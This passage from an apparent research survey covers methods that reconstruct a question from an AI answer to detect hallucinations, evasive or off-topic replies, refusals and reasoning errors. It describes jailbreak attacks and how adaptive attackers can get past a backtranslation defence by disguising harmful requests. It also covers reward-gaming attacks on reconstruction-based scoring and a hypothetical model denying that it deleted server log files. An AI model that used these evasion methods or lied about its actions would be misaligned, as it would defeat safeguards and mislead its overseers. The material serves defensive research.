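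This variant can catch a half-truth if ChatGPT has the right information and detects the conflict. It then catches the error by comparing individual claims with what the model has learned, and recovering the name adds little. In the paper's experiments, reverse validation considerably outperformed earlier detectors that used no outside sources, and it needed fewer tokens and less time.

A follow-up question can also test a claim directly. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models to do this before committing to an answer. The model answers the original question, poses a related one, answers that independently, and then answers the original again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it abstains. On trivia questions, one version of the training cut false answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, from 22% to 10%, while correct answers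 fell from 77% to 74%.

The related question doesn't have to resemble the original, which avoids leakage. If a model's answer is the full sentence "Sydney is Australia's capital," a follow-up question about where the Australian parliament sits could expose the error.

### Results on newer models

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reran InterrogateLLM on eight newer open-weight models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The seven benchmarks covered factual questions, questions about a supplied text, school mathematics, programming and software tool use. GPT-4o judged which answers were false. InterrogateLLM's average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74 for each model, the highest of the six methods that needed no training.

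Its lead was only 0.005 to 0.02 over semantic entropy, the runner-up every time. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. On TriviaQA, the benchmark closest to the original book and capital tasks, InterrogateLLM beat it on six of the eight models and lost on two.

Deng and colleagues adapted the method to handle code and tool use, and they concede that this may take it outside its intended conditions. They also count an explicit "I don't know" as truthful. The question is nearly impossible to reconstruct from such a reply, so these replies lower the check's measured performance, and the figures may understate how well it separates true claims from false ones.

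Deng and colleagues did not include SelfCheckGPT in their comparison. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.58 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT on a different benchmark. That score can't be compared directly with reconstruction's results in the tests by Deng and colleagues, because semantic entropy also scored lower on the *BEACON* benchmark, at 0.60 against roughly 0.69 to 0.72 in their tests.

Detectors that use a model's internal activations can do better. The one Deng and colleagues propose is trained on labelled answers from other models, and it averaged between 0.79 and 0.83 on the six Llama and Qwen models tested. Reconstruction remains attractive where such access or labelled data is missing. However, none of the eight models is near the current frontier. Stronger models may make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors may be confined to a detail, where reconstruction is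 weakest.

### How much the question gives away

A detector can reach an AUC above 0.7 without using any information from the answer. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Their only input was the question, encoded by an embedding model with 22.7 million parameters that could hold little factual knowledge and had no access to Llama. The classifiers reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

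Some topics are harder for a model than others, and the question shows the topic. It also shows the format, and a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, so for some types of question, correct answers are often marked wrong.

Seo and colleagues use the question-only result to estimate how much of a detector's performance reflects the model's own state. On the ParaRel dataset, a detector that read Llama's activations had an AUC of 0.89, where chance is 0.5, and the question-only classifier had 0.83. When they split the data so that the training and test questions came from different topics, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.58, because much of the original success had come from learning which topics were difficult.

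They studied detectors that make their prediction before the model answers, which InterrogateLLM doesn't do. It also has no training labels from which to learn, for example, that the model often gets history questions wrong. But it could still benefit from a similar shortcut, because obscurity affects both the answer and the reconstruction. A model is more likely to invent the cast of an obscure film, and a reconstructor is less likely to recognise that film even from its true cast. False answers would then score lower on average, even if the score didn't distinguish a true cast from an invented one for any particular film.

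The data from Yang and colleagues give an idea of the size of this effect. They chose 300 subjects in three equal groups, according to how many results a Google search returned. Human annotators found errors in 14 of the 100 articles on the best-known subjects, 24 in the middle group and 40 in the most obscure. A detector that knew only the group, and ranked obscure subjects as more suspect, would have an AUC of

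$$\frac{40\,(162 + \tfrac{60}{2}) + 24\,(86 + \tfrac{76}{2}) + 14\cdot\tfrac{86}{2}}{78 \times 222} \approx 0.65$$

The denominator is the number of pairs of one flawed and one accurate article. The numerator is the number of those pairs in which the flawed article has the more obscure subject, counting each tie as half. This detector doesn't read the articles, yet its score covers much of the gap between 0.5 and the 0.71 or more that InterrogateLLM achieves on other data.

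A fairer test would compare true and false answers to the same question. Obscurity, topic and format would then be the same for both answers, so a detector that relied on them would do no better than chance. Yehuda and colleagues report AUCs over whole tasks, with one answer per question, so their results can't separate the detection of false answers from the detection of obscurity, topic or format.

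Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, tried to remove the influence of the question from the model's activations. Despite the title, their method, QAOD, doesn't reconstruct anything. It takes the activations at the end of the question, $h_Q$, and at the end of the answer, $h_A$, both of them long vectors. It then subtracts the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's:

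$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q$$

A small classifier learns to recognise false answers from the remainder, $v_\perp$. Yao and colleagues trained it on general-knowledge questions and tested it on biomedical ones. Its AUC was between 0.72 and 0.78 on four models, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the best existing detectors of this type. On the topics used for training, adding the information about the question back improved the results. One would expect this pattern if the question helps a detector mainly by revealing which topics are difficult.

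Their ablations complicate that reading, because on the two larger models a classifier given only the question's vector still had AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73 on the biomedical questions, at least as good as one given the answer's vector. Seo and colleagues would not attribute all of this performance to a shortcut, since the question's vector comes from the answering model and may reflect whether that model has the relevant knowledge.

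QAOD discards part of the link between question and answer as a distraction, while the reconstruction check uses that link as its signal. The comparison is loose, because a direction shared by the question and answer in a model's activations is not the same as a question that someone could guess from the answer. Still, QAOD's success on unfamiliar topics is some evidence that the signs of falsehood lie largely in what an answer adds to its question.

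### Errors and lies

InterrogateLLM is motivated by repeated police interviews, in which a liar has to keep a story consistent. But the method generates the answer only once, then reconstructs the question from it several times. The model that reconstructs the question, which may not be the one that answered, has no earlier story to keep consistent.

The tests also don't distinguish lies from errors. Yehuda and colleagues compared answers with databases, and Deng and colleagues had a judge compare them with reference answers. Neither group measured what the model believed. Ren and colleagues do measure this in the MASK benchmark, by repeating the question in a neutral setting. Llama-2 had no apparent reason to conceal the cast of *Jumanji*, so its false answers were presumably errors. A good AUC on these tests is therefore not evidence that the check detects lies.

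A model that lacks a fact when it answers also lacks it when it reconstructs the question, so a different model is better for catching errors. A model that lies still has the fact and may use it when it reads its own answer, so the same model is better for catching lies. For very short answers, this could make a lie easier to catch than an error.

The reconstructor's instructions matter here too. Wang and colleagues ask theirs to infer the instruction that produced a response, not the question it would correctly answer. A reconstructor that followed this request closely would allow for false answers. If "Sydney" were a common reply to questions about Australia's capital, the reconstructor might return that question, and the check would miss the lie.

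Researchers could test this directly by starting with facts that a model states correctly in a neutral setting, then giving it a reason to misstate them. They would compare the reconstruction scores of its true and false answers to the same questions. They would need to test both short answers and full sentences, because a deceptive model can choose its wording, for example by restating the question or changing one detail in an otherwise accurate account.

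The score for a denial should depend on how it is worded, not on whether it is true. Suppose someone asks a model that has been managing a server, "Did you delete the log files?" If it replies "No", the reconstructor can't recover the question, except by luck, because the reply fits any yes-or-no question. If it replies "No, I did not delete the log files", the reconstructor can recover the question easily, even if the model did delete them.

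## Does it catch off-topic, evasive and withheld answers?

The check is good at catching answers to the wrong question, and it should catch most vague ones. It tends to miss evasive answers that repeat the question or stay close to it. It also flags an honest "I don't know" as readily as it flags an evasive answer.

The clearest evidence on off-topic answers comes from Wang and colleagues' work on FLIP (flipped inference for prompt reconstruction). They use FLIP as a reward model, a program that scores replies so that selection or training can favour the better ones. The usual approach is to ask a language model to judge the replies, but small models do this badly. They suspected that small models would be better at writing an instruction to fit a reply than at judging it.

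### Staying on topic

The test used 1,313 instructions from four subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each instruction comes with four replies and the reward model has to pick the best one. Random picking is right 25% of the time. The "Focus" subset tests whether a reply keeps to the topic of an ordinary request. The others cover factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions, such as using a particular format.

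Wang and colleagues also had the same models judge the replies in three ways: rating each from 1 to 10, choosing the best from the full list, and comparing them in pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct picks. For judging, it shows the result of the best of the three methods on each subset. The small models have up to 8 billion parameters and the medium ones 12 to 32 billion.

| Subset | FLIP, 13 small models | Best judging method, 13 small models | FLIP, 6 medium models | Best judging method, 6 medium models |
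|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 59.6 | 27.3 | 70.3 | 47.3 |
| Factuality | 27.9 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 21.2 | 26.3 | 36.1 |
| Precise instructions | 23.3 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 21.5 |

FLIP did well only on Focus. This is expected, because FLIP measures whether the instruction can be identified from the reply, and wrong solutions and false claims usually do not change a reply's topic.

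Larger reconstructors improved FLIP's results on Focus but not on factuality. With the medium models, which have presumably learned more facts, the best judging method's factuality score rose from 20.0 to 32.9, while FLIP's stayed at 27.9. One likely reason is that FLIP's reconstructor infers the instruction behind the reply, whether or not the reply answers it correctly. Model size isn't the obstacle, since a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse replies, scores 58.0 on factuality and 71.6 on mathematics, though under slightly more lenient rules.

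Even on Focus, the margins can be narrow. One instruction reads "Reasons for and against the use of the atomic bomb in 1945." The better reply lists arguments on both sides, while the worse one fluently describes how American public opinion changed after the bombings. The reconstructor identified both topics correctly, but the scores were close, at 0.341 and 0.318, because the two reconstructed instructions share many words. The one reconstructed from the worse reply also included the date, which the other left out. A good reply can therefore have a low score, which makes a fixed threshold risky here too.

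FLIP can catch a factual error that changes the apparent request. When asked for 20 animated films from the 1990s, one model included several from after 2000. The reconstructor inferred a request for films from 1991 to 2005, and the score was 0.186, compared with 0.381 for a correct list. But the incorrect list gave the films' real release dates. If the model had dated *Monsters, Inc.* to 1999 instead of 2001, much of the evidence of the error would have disappeared.

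Precise instructions are hard to recover even from a reply that follows them. One user asked for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. From the reply that obeyed, the reconstructor inferred a request for "an emoji representation of politics". The reply that obeyed scored 0.370 and the one that disobeyed scored 0.174, but the reconstruction left out the rule about ending every sentence with an emoji, and two of the five matching words were "of".

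### The size of the advantage

Wang and colleagues report that FLIP outperforms judging by 79.6% on small models. This is the average of its relative gains over three judging methods: 99.4% over individual ratings, 64.3% over choosing from the list and 75.1% over comparing pairs. FLIP averaged 34.5 across the four subsets, while the three methods averaged 17.3, 21.0 and 19.7 respectively. All three judging methods did worse than random picking, so even a modest score looks like a large relative gain.

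The judging methods could fall below 25 because a tie or an unreadable output counted as a wrong pick. In pairwise comparisons, one model with a billion parameters averaged 1.7. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend this rule by arguing that an unreadable verdict is useless in practice. But when they left such cases out, FLIP averaged 40.2 and the judging methods averaged 26.6, 34.3 and 32.9, which reduces FLIP's average relative gain to about 30%.

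Most of the remaining gain came from Focus, where FLIP scored 61.3 and the best judging method scored 40.8. FLIP led by 1 point on factuality and 2 on mathematics, and trailed slightly on precise instructions. These comparisons are rough because the methods failed to produce usable results on different items.

The lead on Focus also shrinks as the models improve. It was 4.3 points with Gemma 3 27B (68.1 to 63.8), but under two points with the 2025 commercial models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Anyone with access to a strong model would probably do better to ask it directly for a judgement, especially about facts or mathematics.

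### Selecting and training with the score

Wang and colleagues next used FLIP to choose among 16 replies from Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the selected replies were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% without selection. On competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 27.1%. These gains are surprising given FLIP's weak results on the same skills in RewardBench 2. Perhaps some of the 16 replies strayed so far from the prompt that the reconstructor could easily eliminate them.

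A simpler score, the word overlap between the instruction and the reply, lowered IFEval to 52.3% and mathematics to 22.3% with 16 candidates. Reconstruction therefore adds something beyond word matching.

In the training experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an intermediate version of OLMo 3 7B Think on 12,000 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT. A small Qwen3 model supplied the rewards, either through FLIP or by rating each reply. The table gives the average over five benchmarks of reasoning, science, mathematics and instruction following.

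| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.3 |
| Ratings by the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 63.5 |
| FLIP with the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 64.6 |
| Ratings by the 4-billion-parameter model | 64.1 |
| FLIP with the 4-billion-parameter model | 64.9 |

FLIP's advantage over ratings was about a point. With the smaller reconstructor, the largest gain was on IFEval, from 75.4 to 81.3. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 44.9 to 43.1. With the larger reconstructor, GPQA accuracy rose to 46.4.

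Rewarding a model when its instructions can be recovered from its reply might teach it to repeat them. Wang and colleagues looked for this in the model's replies to IFBench, a harder test of following instructions. Full verbatim copies of the prompt fell from 5.3% of replies to 2.3% and partial copies from 29.3% to 20.3%, while paraphrases rose from 34.3% to 35.3%. They explain that copying adds little to the reward because the reconstructor draws on the whole reply and doesn't just repeat any instruction it finds there.

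That is reassuring for this training run, but repetition was common throughout. Wang and colleagues describe replies that begin by repeating the instruction as relatively rare. If their three categories don't overlap, though, 69% of the replies on IFBench contained some form of repetition before training and 58% did afterwards. Paraphrasing, which can also help the reconstructor, didn't decline.

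Wang and colleagues also tested deliberate cheating. In each RewardBench 2 item, they chose one of the bad replies at random and inserted a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5 mini. To attack the judging methods, they instead inserted commands such as a demand for the highest score. FLIP lost accuracy but remained the most accurate method at every model size. The attack on FLIP was fairly mild, because its score counts shared words and a paraphrase replaces many of them. A verbatim copy would be stronger, though they point out that a program could easily detect it. They leave defences to future work.

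### Incomplete answers

The Ragas toolkit scores the relevance of an answer in much the same way, but compares the questions by their embeddings. To test how well these scores agree with human judgment, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a question about each of 50 recent Wikipedia pages, answer it normally, and then answer it again "in an incomplete manner". Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair and agreed about 90% of the time.

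Ragas chose the same answer as the humans in 78% of cases. ChatGPT agreed with the humans in 52% of cases when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 40% when asked to rank the two answers. Guessing would give 50%. With only 50 pairs, the 78% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The only bad answers tested were incomplete ones, which drop part of the question and so give the reconstructor less to work with. Es and colleagues didn't test answers that dodge the question while appearing to address it.

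Later comparisons are less favourable. *ARES* (2023), an evaluation system that trains a separate judge for each task, beat Ragas on answer relevance by an average of 14.4 percentage points over six datasets. Embeddings may be part of the reason. When Wang and colleagues replaced word overlap with embedding similarity from the RoBERTa model, FLIP's average accuracy with four Qwen3 reconstructors fell from 37.4 to 27.7.

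Developers still use the measure. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, includes a version of it and interprets low values as a sign of answers that are "off-topic, vague, or incomplete". A low value doesn't show which of these three faults occurred.

### Five ways not to answer

Suppose a journalist asks a drug company, "How many patients died during the drug trial?" The table lists a direct answer and five alternatives, each with a plausible reconstructed question and the word-overlap score FLIP would give.

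| Reply | Reconstructed question | Score | Should the check flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three patients died during the drug trial." | How many patients died during the drug trial? | 1.00 | No |
| "A project of this size always has setbacks, and we learned from ours." | How did the project go? | 0.18 | Yes, it is vague |
| "The drug lowered blood pressure in 212 patients." | In how many patients did the drug lower blood pressure? | 0.50 | Yes, it answers a nearby question |
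| "You ask how many patients died during the drug trial. Safety has always come first for us." | How many patients died during the drug trial? | 1.00 | Yes, it restates the question and avoids it |
| "I don't know." | What is the answer? | 0.00 | No, if it is honest |
| "I don't know how many patients died during the drug trial." | How many patients died during the drug trial? | 1.00 | No, if it is honest |

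The check clearly flags the vague reply. Whether it flags the reply about blood pressure depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would catch it but also reject the good essay on the atomic bomb, which scored 0.341. Embeddings could make the blood pressure reply harder to catch, because the original and reconstructed questions both concern patients in the same drug trial.

The reply that restates the question and then avoids it scores the same as the direct answer. The restated question is the most specific clue in the reply, so ignoring it would usually be a mistake. A careful reconstructor might still notice that the only new information is about safety and guess something like "Is safety important to your company?" Wang and colleagues' argument about copying implies that this sometimes happens.

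"I don't know" gets the lowest score, below the vague reply, while the longer version gets the maximum score. The short and long versions differ only in wording, and are equally honest and equally uninformative about the deaths.

### Politicians' answers

Political interviews contain many real evasions. In *Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models*, Alvarez and Morrier (2024) proposed judging an answer by how accurately one can infer the question from it. By this standard, a poor answer could just as well follow a different question or, at worst, any question. They applied this measure to 58,343 exchanges from 2006 to 2021 in Question Period, the daily session in which members of Canada's House of Commons question the government.

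That was a draft. The published article of the same title (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) reverses the direction and measures how easily a model can pick out the real answer from a random set of candidates when given the question. The score, which Morrier (2025) also uses in *Essays on Political Accountability and Representation*, is the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the answer. A cosine is the same in both directions, so the reversal affects how the model learns its embeddings.

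The direction still changes which answers score well. An answer scores badly in the draft if it fits other questions equally well, and in the published version if other answers fit the question better. For example, "1969" doesn't identify the question about the Moon landing, but it would be easy to pick out for that question from a random set of answers, since few of them would be years. The published results are therefore evidence about a method closely related to the reconstruction check, rather than the check itself.

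Most of the ministers' answers were at least moderately relevant, and far more relevant than random replies would be. Ministers tended to give more relevant answers to members of the government's own party, smaller parties and parties with similar politics than to the official opposition. In the draft's results, questions about broken promises, alleged corruption and expense scandals tended to get less relevant answers. Evasion would produce this pattern, but answers on some topics may also be easier to match to their questions.

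Alvarez and Morrier describe their original criterion as necessary but not sufficient for a good answer, and acknowledge that a reply which merely restates the question satisfies it. They also argue that an attempt to divert attention works only if it has no semantic relation to the question, but the replies in other collections suggest that a diversion can work even when it is related.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY, a competition to detect evasion in interviews with four US presidents. It cites earlier research in which politicians gave explicit answers to 39–46% of questions in televised interviews, compared with 70–89% for other people. Human annotators sorted the presidents' answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies, and then into nine finer types. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes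 one of the entries, reports that 31% of the answers were explicit and 21% were dodges.

Some evasive replies stay very close to the question. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives examples that its classifier wrongly labelled as clear. In one, from February 2016, a reporter asked Barack Obama, "Would you consider a recess appointment if your nominee is not granted a hearing?" A recess appointment lets a president fill a post without the Senate's approval while the Senate is away. Obama replied that there was plenty of time for the regular procedure and that he expected hearings and a vote. A reconstructor might guess "Do you expect the Senate to vote on your nominee?", which has the same subject and setting as the real question but leaves out the recess appointment.

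The check would probably do better on another of the classifier's mistakes. In June 2006 a reporter asked George W. Bush, "Do you have a specific target for how much you want the violence reduced?" He answered, "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier labeled this assertive phrase a clear reply. The answer doesn't mention violence, so a reconstructor given only the answer might guess a question about money or troops.

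The best system in the competition scored 0.89 on the three broad categories and 0.68 on the nine types, where 1 is perfect. It identified the type of evasion first and worked out the broad category from that. The five leading systems for the broad categories prompted large language models, and all the competitors had both the question and the answer. The scores therefore show what a direct comparison can achieve, not how well reconstruction works. A useful experiment would be to hide the questions in the same dataset, reconstruct them from the answers, and see which of the nine types score low.

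Such an experiment would have to control for answer length, since longer answers usually give a reconstructor more information about the question. In *PolERo* (2026), a collection of about 3,600 exchanges with Romanian politicians, clear replies averaged 88 words, ambivalent ones 67 and clear non-replies 40. Half of the dodges had 13 words or fewer. A reconstructor that seemed to detect evasion could therefore be partly detecting short answers.

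### Honest abstention

A low score for "I don't know" is a correct measurement, but it should not be treated as a fault in the answer. Alvarez and Morrier similarly argue that ministers who lack the relevant facts should admit this, explain why they can't answer at once and reply later, rather than risk misleading the House.

In the version of the CLARITY annotation scheme that *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) used, claiming ignorance and declining to answer both count as clear non-replies, while dodging and deflection count as ambivalent. A reconstruction score instead places both kinds of answer on one scale, where the briefest admissions of ignorance rank at the bottom, below most dodges.

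One remedy is to look for open abstentions first and reconstruct the question only from the remaining answers. The check then depends most on telling openly withheld answers from evasive ones, and people often disagree about which is which. Thomas and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.97 for telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.65 for telling clear non-replies from ambivalent ones.

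An open claim of ignorance can also be false. A president or a language model may say "I don't know" while knowing the answer, and only separate evidence of what the speaker knows, such as answers to the neutral questions in the MASK benchmark, could show this.

Using the score as a reward could train a model to guess rather than admit ignorance, unless the program scores abstentions separately. If GRPO compares seven replies that name a capital city with a bare "I don't know", the "I don't know" will probably get the lowest reward, even if all seven cities are wrong.

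### Refusals and harmful requests

Wang and colleagues left the safety subset of RewardBench 2 out of their tests because the right response to its prompts is to refuse. If a user asks for instructions to build a bomb, a reply that supplies them gets a high score because the request is easy to reconstruct from it. The correct reply, "I can't help with that", gets a low score because it could follow almost any harmful request. They suggest reversing the sign of the score for such prompts.

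Reversing the sign isn't enough. A program would first have to establish which requests are harmful, because reversing the score for ordinary questions would reward useless answers. The reversed score would also penalise a proper refusal such as "I can't explain how to build a bomb", because it names the request. Meaningless text would receive a very high score.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, avoid these problems by using the reconstructed request differently. Their target is jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies with it. The disguise is in the prompt, but the harmful content has to appear in the reply. The defence works as follows:

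1. The model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user receives a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a reconstructor reads the answer and infers the request. If several requests are possible, its instructions are to give the most harmful one.
3. The program calculates the forward probability of the original answer given the inferred request. If this is too low, the inference was probably poor, and the user receives the original answer.
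4. If the inferred request passes this test, the model responds to it as if it were a new prompt.
5. If the model refuses the inferred request, the user receives a refusal. If it complies, the user receives the original answer.

The program never compares the inferred request with the real prompt. A difference between them is useful, because the inferred request should lack the disguise. No one has to label the prompt as harmful in advance, because the test is whether the model answers the plain version. Step 3 protects harmless prompts from the reconstructor's bad guesses, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

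Wang, Bai and colleagues tested the defence on 50 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed against Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model with weak safeguards. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN are programs that search for effective jailbreaks. The other defences rephrase the prompt, alter it at random several times, or ask the model to rate how harmful its own answer is.

| Attack | No defence | Best rival defence | Inferring the request |
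|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8% | 92% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| PAIR, run without the defence | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, run against the defence | 8% | 6% | 56% |

The test was lenient towards the defences, because an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the final reply 10 on a scale of 1 to 10. The advantage was also smaller on Llama-2, where the rival defences already stopped most attacks.

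Asking Vicuna to rate its own answers stopped only 30% of the GCG attacks. The small models in FLIP also did better at reconstructing a request than at giving a judgement. Vicuna could apparently refuse a plain harmful request more reliably than it could recognise a harmful answer.

The last row shows that the defense is weakest against attackers who can adapt to it. PAIR revises its prompts in response to the model's replies, and when it could test them against the defended model, the share of failed attacks fell from 94% to 56%. An attacker can't write the model's answer directly, but can ask for an answer that hides its own purpose, for example by using innocent names for dangerous materials. The reconstructor may then infer a harmless request, which the model will accept.

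## Does it catch mistakes in reasoning?

Reconstructing the question catches misreadings of the problem but misses calculation errors. A wrong sum doesn't change which problem a solution is about. This is probably why the reconstruction score that Wang and colleagues used barely beat random picking on mathematics.

Researchers also use "backward" for two checks that do catch miscalculations. One hides a number in the problem and asks a model to calculate that number from the answer. The other shows the model the whole problem and asks whether the answer satisfies its conditions. The model sees most or all of the question in both checks, so neither reconstructs the question from the answer alone.

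All three are alternatives to majority voting, also called self-consistency, in which a model solves the problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting needs no checker, and the computation used for checking could instead generate more solutions to vote on. Plain voting over 25 solutions averaged 55.5% accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026). Weighting the votes by a verifier's scores averaged 55.0% with almost the same number of tokens.

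### One problem, four solutions

*RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a problem about a bridge that can carry 5,000 pounds. A delivery truck and its driver weigh 3,755 pounds, and each box weighs 15 pounds. How many boxes can the truck take across? The answer is (5,000 − 3,755) / 15 = 1,245 / 15 = 83.

ChatGPT got this wrong by assuming each box weighed 16 pounds. The table shows that real error and two made-up ones. The fourth column gives the weight limit calculated from the answer, as 3,755 + 15 × the number of boxes.

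| Solution | Answer | Problem rebuilt from the solution | Limit worked out from the answer | Does the load fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 83 | Same as the original | 5,000 | Yes, and 84 boxes would not |
| Arithmetic slip: 1,245 / 15 = 73 | 73 | Same as the original | 4,850 | Yes, but so would 74 boxes |
| Invented condition: 1,245 / 16 | 77 | Boxes weigh 16 pounds | 4,910 | Yes, but so would 78 boxes |
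| Overlooked condition: 5,000 / 15 | 333 | No weight for the truck | 8,750 | No |

The solution with the arithmetic slip still includes 5,000, 3,755 and 15, so the problem is fully recoverable and its reverse probability is about as high as it is for the correct solution. The solution that overlooks the truck doesn't include 3,755. Even if the reconstructor guesses that the problem gave a weight for the truck, and treats every whole number from 1 to 5,000 as equally likely, the reverse probability falls by a factor of 5,000, or about 12 bits.

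Working out the limit exposes all three errors. Testing the load exposes the slip only if we also check whether 73 boxes is the maximum, because a truck carrying 73 boxes can cross the bridge safely.

The same limit applies when a model reasons in vectors instead of words. *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the problem from those vectors to check whether they still contain the problem's conditions. The paper calls this a structural check, not "a certificate of correctness".

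### Rebuilding the whole problem

RCoT, short for reversing chain-of-thought, turns the reconstruction into feedback:

1. The model solves the problem step by step.
2. It reads only its solution and writes the problem that the solution seems to answer.
3. It breaks both the original and the rebuilt problem into lists of conditions.
4. It checks whether each condition in one list follows from the other list, and whether both problems ask the same question.
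5. If it finds no difference, the answer stands. Otherwise the program tells the model that its solution is wrong, lists the differences and asks for a revision.

The method looks for three kinds of error: invented conditions (such as the 16-pound box), overlooked conditions, and misread questions. In one problem, a meeting has moved to "tomorrow, 10/16/1924", and the problem asks for the date one year before today. ChatGPT overlooked "tomorrow" and took October 16 as today's date. In an example of a misread question, people in a cave 1,218 feet deep have reached 849 feet, and the problem asks how much farther they have to go. ChatGPT correctly found 369 feet, but then calculated how long the descent would take and gave that as its answer.

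Step 3 matters because a model easily overlooks differences between two whole texts. In one problem, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles, and the question is how many groups of 3 she can make from the eggs. In the rebuilt problem, the question was about groups of any items. ChatGPT judged the two versions to be the same when it compared them directly, but detected the difference when it compared them condition by condition. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RCoT lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 74.2% with direct comparison and raised it to 82.0% with condition-by-condition comparison.

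Those results come from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models solve such problems easily. Across seven sets of problems, RCoT's gains ranged from 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points. Part of the gain came from giving ChatGPT a second attempt. It scored 80.0% on GSM8K when it was told that its answer was wrong but wasn't given the list of differences.

Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by hand and counted how often RCoT found the cause.

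| Error | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked condition | 5 | 1 |
| Invented condition | 16 | 15 |
| Misread question | 5 | 3 |
| Other, such as errors of calculation or logic | 0 | 55 |

RCoT found 26 of the 45 misreadings and none of the other 55 errors, as we'd expect from the truck example. The count covers only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often RCoT flags correct ones as wrong.

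A single run of RCoT uses about as many tokens as ten ordinary solutions. It averaged 79.4% over the seven sets, while a vote over 30 solutions averaged 83.5%. Three runs of RCoT combined with voting averaged 84.5% and used slightly fewer tokens than the 30 solutions. That one-point lead could be chance, since each sample had at most 256 problems. Xue and colleagues didn't compare one run of RCoT with a vote over ten solutions.

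Like Yin and colleagues' reverse-probability method, *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) uses reconstruction to choose between solutions, but only when a vote among them is indecisive. Kim and Yoon worked with eight models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters, whose answers often vary too much for a clear majority. Each model solves a problem five times, and if at least three solutions agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a separate model, Flan-T5, writes a question from each solution, and the method chooses the solution whose question is most similar to the original. The similarity score is a weighted sum of BLEU, which measures shared word sequences (0.4), and the cosine between the questions' embeddings (0.6).

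On GSM8K, 36% of the votes were indecisive. In these cases, the most common answer was right 19.2% of the time, and the answer chosen by reconstruction was right 22.1% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the two accuracies were 26.5% and 28.7%.

The largest gain was on StrategyQA, from 36.9% to 48.0%, but only 6% of the votes there were indecisive. Its questions are yes-or-no, so five usable answers always produce a majority, and a vote can be indecisive only if some solutions end without a usable answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding those solutions, and 48.0% is still no better than random guessing.

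Across all 48 combinations of model and benchmark, CCQA beat voting by about 0.9 points on average, but it did worse in five. The best result was on the MultiArith word problems, where Meta's Llama 3.2 3B rose from 93.9% to 98.9%.

CCQA depended heavily on the model that reconstructed the question. Kim and Yoon first tried Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Flan-T5 without extra training, and none of them wrote adequate questions. After training on reversed question–answer pairs, only Flan-T5 did. Wang and colleagues had found small models relatively good at inferring instructions, but a word problem is harder to rebuild because every number matters. Kim and Yoon also compared other similarity measures and tuned the weights using results on reasoning benchmarks, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new problems.

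For mathematics, CCQA instructs Flan-T5 to preserve every number in the solution. In one example, Marco and his father have 30 pounds of strawberries together, and the father's weigh 11 pounds. If a solution wrongly calculated 30 − 11 = 29, Flan-T5 could still reconstruct the original question exactly. CCQA's small gains are consistent with a check that detects only some errors.

The comparison with voting matched the number of solutions but not the total computation. When the vote is indecisive, CCQA also has to write five short questions. This takes little computation compared with generating five solutions from a model with 3 billion parameters, so CCQA probably beats voting there with nearly equal computation. This is less clear for the smallest model, because Flan-T5 has 258 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the model it checks.

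### Hiding one number

The method in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) leaves most of the problem visible. A model proposes several answers. For each one, the model combines the question and the answer into a statement, which the program adds to the problem. The program then replaces one number in the problem with X and asks the model for the value of X. It repeats this ten times for every number and selects the answer that leads to the most correct values.

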